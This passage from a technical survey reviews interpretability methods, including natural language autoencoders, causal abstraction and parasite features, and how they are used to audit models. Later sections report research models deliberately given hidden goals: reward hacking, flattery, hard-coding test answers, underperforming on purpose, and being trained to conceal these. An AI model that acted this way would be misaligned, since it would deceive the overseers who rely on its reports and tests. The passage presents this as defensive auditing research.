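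They then trained a target model on biographies of fictional people, which contained facts the verbaliser could not have learned. The activations came from prompts that named a person without giving the facts. The LatentQA verbaliser got the country of origin right 72% of the time when the facts followed stereotypes about names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. Its answers about the shuffled people matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the facts the target model had learned. On a third version, in which the attributes were invented too, both verbalisers scored zero on every question.

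The zero scores are weaker evidence against the verbaliser than they appear, because a verbaliser that has never encountered an invented food's name is unlikely to produce it, however well it decodes the activation. The shuffled version is a fairer test, but when the prompt contains only a person's name, the activations may not contain the fact. The model might retrieve the person's favourite food only when asked about it.

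The reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues taught facts about invented people to the verbaliser but not to the target, is harder to dismiss. The LatentQA verbaliser gave the correct answer about these people 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the verbaliser was presenting its own knowledge as the target's.

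### Replies to the objection

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 35%. The oracles therefore extract some information found only in the target's weights. They also miss most of it, though nobody knows how much was there to extract. In a related test, simple probes reached only 25%.

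*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more direct reply. It applies the same verbaliser to three Taboo versions of one base model, with identical text in the prompt, and gets three different answers. The text and the verbaliser are the same each time, so neither text inversion nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain the difference. It has to come from the activations. This is a much better design than comparing scores, and anyone who proposes a new verbaliser could repeat it.

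In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the questions, it was more accurate when it read a verbaliser's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions must have added something useful, but the activations may not have already contained the answers, because the verbaliser was trained to write about texts and may have made some of the inferences itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone.

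### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can offer a plausible yes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by describing an activation without being asked a specific question. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

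An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Training goes as follows:

1. Cut many texts off at random points and record the activation of the last token, typically from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at each of those points. Train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.
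3. Take a new activation *h* and let the verbaliser write a description *z*. The reconstructor reads only *z* and returns its estimate *R*(*z*).
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with a small error, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style. Train the reconstructor to reduce the same error, and return to step 3.

The quantity that both parts try to reduce is the average of

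‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

After step 2, the reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. By the end of training, they explained 60 to 80% in three Claude models. The method takes a lot of compute because each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". To test whether the description reflected a plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in it to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. "Rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and about half of the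 attempts made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this is weaker evidence about what the model was doing before anyone steered it. A stricter test is to replace the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text. This did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote, but it did change what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

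NLAs have also recovered planted secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of its Taboo versions and had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most versions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to recover a goal planted in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. On nine prompts, some quite general, the NLA's descriptions increasingly mentioned reward-model flaws as the NLA's training went on, and sometimes named the Oxford study.

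None of the made-up documents were in the NLA's own training text. But both of its parts began as copies of the model under test, so the verbaliser's weights already contained information about the Oxford study. Li and colleagues warned about this situation. NLAs trained at a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned particular flaws but not reward models, which is some evidence that the verbaliser was not simply repeating that information. A cleaner control would give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku and count how often the study still appeared in its output.

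### What rebuilding an activation can check

A description that lets the reconstructor rebuild an activation must contain a lot of information about it. This rules out a verbaliser that ignores its input, but the description can still be false.

For example, in the film-review network, review A has three words of praise and one of complaint, which give the activations *d* = 2 and *t* = 4. Suppose the verbaliser always reports one word too many of each kind, so it describes A as having four words of praise and two of complaint. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to subtract one from each number, and would get *d* = 3 − 1 = 2 and *t* = 3 + 1 = 4. The pair would rebuild every activation perfectly, even though every description was false.

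A true description can also leave out how the network uses an activation. "Three words of praise and one of complaint" is correct and rebuilds both activations, but it does not reveal that the network uses *d* and ignores *t*. Šekrst and Geld make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), arguing that a sentence can identify an activation without giving any correct information about what the activation does. Chalnev reached a similar view of his own results in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which he took to show that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

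NLAs make many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA falsely described the text as citing a particular chronicle that it never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved greatly. In some early runs without step 2, the explanations degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions got better.

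They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt it more on average, but the pattern was too noisy to identify individual false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false claims, so a sentence about the wrong Korean king may still help the reconstructor by indicating the right dynasty.

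To check for hidden codes, researchers also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the meaning and not in odd choices of words. This check would not catch the film-review verbaliser, because the right activations could still be reconstructed from a paraphrase of "four words of praise and two of complaint".

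Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. But all of these measurements concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They give little evidence of whether claims such as "the model suspects a test" are true, and those are the claims people most want to rely on.

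For those claims, the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. Signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test became more common when they steered the model towards that idea. Making the test prompts more realistic did not make these signs more common, and often made them less common. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. Probes for test awareness have a similar problem, because they may be detecting the format of the prompt instead.

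More training does not necessarily help either. Bazzani and Mossing scored their NLAs on several tasks during 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All the scores rose over the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the method behind a maths answer and the period of a book, while the reconstructions continued to improve. A reward for claims that a language model judged to be true made the descriptions more accurate when used briefly at the end of training, but vague when used throughout.

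One of Bazzani and Mossing's tasks comes close to testing faithfulness. Qwen3-8B sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answers the last question wrongly, the researchers remove the mark and see whether the answer changes, which tells them whether the mark misled it. A judge then has to decide from the NLA's description whether the model was misled. Scores on this task did not improve after the first 100 rounds, and changes to the NLA's design did not raise them. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and co-authors, in which NLAs and other tools that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in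 which case better verbalisers could not supply it.

### Which representations a model can put into words

Some of what happens in a model may not be expressible in words at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approached this without training a verbaliser. They measured how a small change in the activation *h*ₗ at layer *l* affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix *J*ₗ for each layer. Their Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens:

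lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)),

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to score possible next tokens, and "norm" rescales the activation first. A token ranks high if the activation tends to make the model say it, now or later, across many different contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

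Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of activation space made up of a few such directions at a time. It holds only a small share of what the model represents, and its contents are readable only after the early layers. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, the model also uses the same J-space content for different purposes. For example, once "France" is there, the model can name its capital, currency or continent.

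These results come from interventions, so they support a stronger claim than a verbaliser's description does. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. The lens also leaves less room for fabrication because it applies a fixed formula and returns only single tokens. The reader still has to interpret the words, and concepts that take several tokens to name need an extended version of the method.

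The findings suggest that much of a model's deliberate reasoning passes through representations that words can describe, so people may be able to read it. These descriptions would still be incomplete, because most of the model's processing takes place outside the J-space, perhaps including the addition that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility of a model with a backdoor that cannot put its own trigger into words, even though other tools can detect it.

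The J-space contains what the model is disposed to say, but a trained verbaliser might learn to read other information too, as the descriptions of authors' ages and native languages may show. However, the researchers had chosen those properties in advance and could check them. If a verbaliser does not mention a hidden aim, the model may have none, the aim may be in another layer, or the verbaliser may not have been trained to describe that kind of information.

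## Testing explanations by intervening, and why several can pass

Much of the best evidence in the earlier sections came from interventions, such as removing a property from a model's activations (amnesic probing) or swapping one feature for another and checking the new answer (circuit tracing). These experiments tested one property or feature at a time, but a full explanation claims that the model carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers test such claims with a framework called causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations.

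### A worked example

A standard example comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects, (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and judges whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but other primates have not shown that they can.

An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. *S*₁ records whether *a* equals *b*, *S*₂ records whether *c* equals *d*, and the answer is yes if *S*₁ and *S*₂ agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network with hand-picked weights that implements this algorithm. In a simplified version, every input is 0 or 1 and the first layer has four units:

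*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*), *h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*), *h*₃ = max(0, *c* − *d*), *h*₄ = max(0, *d* − *c*).

If *a* equals *b*, then *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. *h*₃ and *h*₄ do the same for *c* and *d*. The rest of the network computes |(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄)| and outputs yes if the result is 0. The proposed explanation matches *S*₁ to *h*₁ and *h*₂, and *S*₂ to *h*₃ and *h*₄.

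An interchange intervention tests this explanation by activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations that match one variable with those from another input, the source. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the answers. Suppose the base is 1, 1, 0, 0, for which the answer is yes, and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0, for which *S*₁ is false. Setting *S*₁ to false in the algorithm's run on the base changes the answer to no, because only the second pair now counts as matching. Copying *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0 from the source into the network's run on the base gives |1 − 0| = 1, so the network's answer is also no.

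Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. The table compares the right explanation with one that matches *S*₁ to *h*₁ alone.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network, *h*₁ and *h*₂ copied | Network, only *h*₁ copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no | no | no |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no | no | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no | no | no |
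| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes | no |

On these four cases, the right explanation has an IIA of 100% and the other has 50%. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, the figures are 100% and 66%.

This test can distinguish between explanations that fidelity cannot. When the inputs are 0 or 1, an algorithm that first compares *a* with *c* and *b* with *d* also gives the right answer on every input, so the two algorithms always give the same answers. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 produce identical activations in the first layer, although *a* equals *c* only in the first input, so nothing in that layer can represent whether *a* equals *c*.

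### Distributed alignment search

Networks that learn from data rarely store a variable in a few units of its own. Geiger and co-authors had earlier trained a network on the equality task and could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of units. They found a match after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations with a new set of perpendicular directions.

Their method is called distributed alignment search (DAS), and it works as follows:

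1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates that each variable will occupy.
2. Apply an alignment map to the activations of the base and the source. The map gives the activations new coordinates and must be reversible. In standard DAS it is a rotation.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, reverse the map, and let the network finish its computation.
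4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the map by gradient descent so that they agree more often. The network's weights do not change.

If a variable occupies one coordinate, along a direction *v* of length one, step 3 turns the base activation *h*_b into

*h*_b + (*v* · (*h*_s − *h*_b)) *v*,

where *h*_s is the source activation. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs of inputs that the search did not use.

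Unlike a probe, which learns to predict a property, DAS learns to change the output in the way the algorithm requires. A high IIA therefore partly measures how well the search optimized for this, and the search can sometimes succeed by making the network work in a way it otherwise would not.

### States the model never meets

In the last row of the table, copying *h*₁ alone made *h*₁ and *h*₂ both equal to 1. No input can produce this state, because *a* cannot be both larger and smaller than *b*. The network's answer in that state is therefore a poor guide to how it handles real inputs.

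Ablation can cause the same problem. Suppose a unit's activation is always 5 or 6, and the next layer subtracts 5 from it. If we set the unit to zero, the next layer gets −5 instead of the usual 0 or 1. The output might change drastically, and a researcher might conclude that the unit was very important when it carried only a small distinction. Setting the unit to its average, 5.5, disturbs the next layer less, but the unit never has that value either. Copying an activation from another run gives the unit a value it can have, though the combination with the other units' values may still be impossible.

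Such departures do not always matter. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Grant and co-authors that distinguishes harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that the network does not normally use. It also mentions evidence that language models can compensate for a missing component, so an ablation with little effect does not prove that the model wasn't using that component.

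### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed how patching along a direction can activate a dormant pathway. In a version of the paper's example, a network has one input *x* and three units, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. Its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. The table shows the result of patching from a source with *x* = 3 into a base with *x* = 1.

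| What the researcher copies | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The network passes *x* to the output only through *h*₃, yet patching along a direction that leaves *h*₃ unchanged has the full effect. The two runs differ in *h*₁, which does not affect the output. The patch uses that difference to change *h*₂, which does affect the output but is zero in every unpatched run. DAS could select this direction, since it has perfect IIA.

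Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patch along what is left. In the example, only *h*₂ is left, and the effect disappears. The second is to measure how much the examples vary along the remaining direction. Here they don't vary at all, because *h*₂ is always zero.

Wu and co-authors, including Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the original paper, published a reply in 2024. According to *Parasite Features*, the reply argues that a genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions does not make an explanation unfaithful.

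The example supports this argument up to a point. The network's activations vary along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₃ equally, and patching along it gives the right output of 3. Although the output does not depend on *h*₁, that direction still reasonably describes where the network stores *x*. The halfway direction is misleading because it relies on *h*₂. In a large network few directions are completely dormant, so researchers have to judge how much unusual activity is too much. The reply shows that the illusion is harder to diagnose than the toy example suggests, but researchers still need to check for it.

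Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined why intervening on a direction found by DAS often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score for DAS is two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. Some researchers had taken such results as a sign that DAS isolates concepts especially well.

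A simpler explanation is that the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the output is 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂, and both units are higher by 1 in the source. Copying both raises the output by 1, but copying *h*₁ alone raises it by 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

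Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training target, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input. This removed most of the excess at the last activation before the output across fourteen models. They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole activation. This check is useful and takes little compute, but it would not catch the illusion in the table, where the misleading patch has exactly the same effect as copying all three units.

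### Any network, any algorithm

Standard DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. A more flexible map can itself perform much of the algorithm's computation.

A different network could solve the equality task by memorising the answer to each of the 16 possible inputs. It would store the answer for the current input in a unit *w* and output it. Another unit, *u*, would be 1 when *a* equals *b*, but no later part of the network would use *u*. The network would never compute whether *c* equals *d* or compare two relations.

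The network can still pass every interchange test for the algorithm that does both. The researcher defines *S*₁ as *u* and *S*₂ as whether *u* equals *w*. For the base 1, 1, 0, 0, both units are 1, so *S*₂ is true. The researcher then sets *S*₁ to false and leaves *S*₂ alone. Because *S*₂ is still true, *u* and *w* must be equal, so reversing the map sets both to 0. The network then answers no, as the algorithm requires, but the map computed the new answer and the network only output it. Geiger and colleagues use a circuit of this kind to illustrate their own account.

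Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps exist very widely. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them in a list, as one could with all finite texts.
- Every layer preserves all the information in the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
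- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the network can be mapped perfectly to *any* algorithm for the task. The proof uses the fact that the activations determine the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and store it in its own coordinate. After a swap, the reversed map can compute the algorithm's new output and choose an activation that makes the network produce it.

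The hand-built equality network does not meet the assumption about preserving information, which is why no map, however flexible, could find "*a* equals *c*" in its first layer. Language models are more likely to meet it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely do, if one ignores rounding in real computers. Some of the other assumptions can also fail, but they are not unusual requirements for a large network.

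The theorem shows that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order or the reverse order the second time.

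With a flexible non-linear map, IIA clearly fails the random baseline, reaching 100% on models of every size whose weights were still random. The theorem does not cover these models because they cannot do the task. The map must have produced activations that made a random network output the right name.

More encouragingly, simpler maps began to fit the 410-million-parameter model as it trained. The model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training, and a linear map came close only when the model was fully trained. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This suggests that training puts the variable into a simpler form, and that the complexity of the map a model needs may be more informative than the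 best score any map can achieve. Description length served a similar purpose for probes.

However, researchers have not agreed on a limit to how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that the network doesn't use.

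Testing on new kinds of input helps. When the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names instead of a rule that applied to all of them.

### Do simpler maps restore the content?

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem by comparing it to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, if the definition of computation is loose enough, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Many philosophers responded by requiring the right causal relations between the system's parts, but the new theorem shows that this requirement is not enough by itself.

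A complicated map still lets someone control the network and predict the result of each swap, so Geiger and colleagues don't consider it illegitimate. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

Their reason is that people want explanations to apply to untested inputs and to the model after further training. If a child solves the equality task by comparing two relations, we would expect them to solve it with arrows after seeing it only with shapes and faces. A map built around the particular shapes and faces in an experiment gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore want maps that describe parts the system relies on, and think this may justify preferring linear ones. They cite a study by Huang and co-authors in which linear maps helped predict how models would behave on new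 versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

Their claim that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the maps that the theorem requires, even with multi-layered non-linear networks, is true of only one of the three algorithms tested on the equality task. That algorithm copies the first input and then computes the answer, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every map. For the other two, non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, and non-linear maps also worked on the language models. The difficulty of learning a map therefore does not reliably protect against misleading maps.

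Allowing only linear maps makes passing the tests somewhat informative again. No linear map could pass all the tests on the network that memorised its answers, because the new value of *w* depends on a combination of three yes-or-no values that a weighted sum cannot capture. Linear maps also failed to align the random language models perfectly. But *Parasite Features*, a later paper that shares some authors with the theorem paper, shows that linear maps can still produce convincing false explanations.

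The paper's central example is a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Suppose a model has a unit *g* that is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but affects nothing. A second unit, *k*, makes the verb singular when it is −1 and plural when it is 1. Both subjects are singular, so *k* is −1 for each.

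A linear map can have the coordinates *g* and *k* − *g*. In the sentence about the man, the second coordinate is −1 − (−1) = 0. If the researcher copies only the first coordinate from the sentence about the woman, *g* becomes 1 and *k* − *g* stays at 0, so *k* must also become 1. The model then predicts a plural verb. The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender controls the verb, although the map created the only connection between them. A rotation to the direction halfway between *g* and *k* would have moved *k* only to 0, so a slightly more flexible map can make a large difference.

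Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It links one direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found one for this rule in Pythia-1B, using maps that rotate the activations and then apply a further linear change to just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

A rule about gender and verbs is unlikely to fool anyone. The second example is more worrying because researchers had taken the explanation seriously. They had proposed in an earlier benchmark that language models might have a variable for the carried one in sums such as 27 + 64. This variable could not be found in Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, but it could using the more flexible maps. For example, copying the variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the learned intervention often produced such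 changes.

To see whether the model needed this variable, Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map had used. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not depend on the supposed carry, although they acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the loss.

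They also prove that parasite features can exist whenever the inputs separate clearly enough along one direction and another direction steers the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. Limiting the map therefore makes a high IIA more informative but not sufficient. The parasite features passed tests on new examples from the same tasks, but the ablation exposed them. A claim that a network implements an algorithm needs evidence from both IIA and ablation, along with tests on inputs that differ from those used to find the map.

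### Several explanations of one small network

The difficulties so far come from learned maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided them in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three units each. If it has one output unit, it has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which connections to keep.

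A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues found that neither approach led to a unique explanation:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- A single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a series of logic gates.
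- More than one algorithm could reach an IIA of 100%. For XOR they tried only two algorithms, and both did.
- A single algorithm could match several different groups of units equally well.

Even a small network can contain several circuits that each reproduce its behaviour. Suppose three units each compute the right answer independently, and the network answers yes if at least one of them is active. Any one, two or all three of these units will reproduce the network's behaviour, which makes seven circuits. Three of these circuits have only one unit, so preferring the smallest circuit still leaves three candidates. Each circuit is a correct account of one way to get the answer, but deleting a one-unit circuit would not remove the behaviour, because the other two units would still produce it.

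It is harder to accept that two algorithms both pass the test perfectly, because they describe different intermediate steps. The many possible locations for a variable are also a problem. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in a network the variable is represented.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model might accept any explanation that lets them do that. Someone who wants to know how the model works would need stricter criteria, or several independent kinds of evidence for the same explanation. The networks in the study were tiny, so the results do not show how many explanations a typical large model has. But they show that an explanation can score perfectly on the usual tests without being the only one, and larger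 networks have more room for alternatives.

Joshi and colleagues offer a useful way to report such results. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only a test with a magnet tells them apart. An experiment on a model can likewise usually identify only a set of explanations that its interventions cannot distinguish. A researcher can report what the explanations in that set have in common and what further intervention would separate them. This is more informative than choosing one explanation, as a researcher does by training a single sparse autoencoder when a different random seed would have produced other features.

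Another remedy is to treat a circuit as a statistical estimate from a sample of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research that took this approach and found that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits returned by EAP-IG, a popular discovery method. Researchers can repeat the search on many samples and report how often each component appears. *Certified Circuits* goes further and seeks guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

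Such methods can expose findings that depend on an accidental choice of prompts, but they do not show that a circuit is unique. In the network with three duplicate units, a program that always examined the units in the same order would return the same circuit every time, even though the other six circuits also exist.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when a researcher has decided what counts as a good circuit, finding the best one may be impractical because each additional component doubles the number of possible circuits. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³, before counting its other components or the connections between them.

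A problem with many possible solutions can still be easy, because a clever method may not need to check them all. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham for the stronger result that finding a minimal circuit is intractable. Such worst-case results mean that no fast method is likely to succeed on every network, but a method may still do well on many of the networks that people train.

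In practice, researchers use approximations. A common one removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output. In the example with three duplicate units, removing any single unit changes nothing, so a researcher who tested each separately would conclude that none of them matters. A researcher who left each unit out while testing the next would keep only the last one tested, so the circuit would depend on the order of the tests. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* also notes that the results can depend heavily on the performance measure and on how large a change in performance the researcher tolerates. The paper partly avoids these problems by giving every connection a weight instead of deciding whether to keep or discard it.

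These difficulties arise even if nobody is trying to conceal anything. Cryptographers have shown that some models can contain behaviour that no inspector with realistic computing power could detect.

### What is left of "any trained model"

Researchers can attach a causal explanation to a model with random weights and get a perfect score on intervention tests, so doing the same with a trained model is not evidence that the model learned anything like that explanation.

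The strongest version of the claim is a guarantee that a complete and faithful explanation can be found for any trained model. It would have to cover networks with many duplicate circuits, networks on which every fast search fails, and networks designed to resist inspection. No known method could support such a guarantee, and the cryptographic result rules out an efficient method for at least some models.

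A particular model may still be explainable. The models people use may be much easier to explain than the worst case, and the finding that simpler maps fit better as training proceeds is some reason for hope. But a researcher has to show that the explanation holds for the model and behaviour in question, with a limit on the map's complexity chosen before seeing the results. The claim is stronger if the same method fails on a copy of the model with random weights.

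## What explanation layers find in audits and monitoring

An explanation layer can reveal something true about a model without matching its whole computation. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a Taboo model that had learned to give hints about the word "smile" without saying it. The researchers read its activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to earlier layers to see which words score highest. While the model wrote its hints, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37. This exposed the secret word, though it doesn't explain how the model chooses its hints.

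An auditor without the tool might also have learned the secret by asking the model the right question. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers have to compare auditors with and without it on models whose secret only the organisers know.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic organised an audit of this kind (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They used made-up documents to give a language model a hidden objective related to reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring), then trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

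Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), probably referring to this audit. But Marks and co-authors also questioned the model in two unusual ways. In user persona sampling, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Either method can reveal things that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

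The result shows that auditors can find a planted objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributed. The organisers also can't repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer. For these reasons, Trenton Bricken and co-authors had language model agents audit the same model later in 2025.

Auditors cannot always find a problem by questioning a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and co-authors, in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not tell which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

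### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench extends the comparison to 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or passing programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of keeping the secret, while the stricter one, KTO, also penalised confessions. These combinations give 56 models.

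The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
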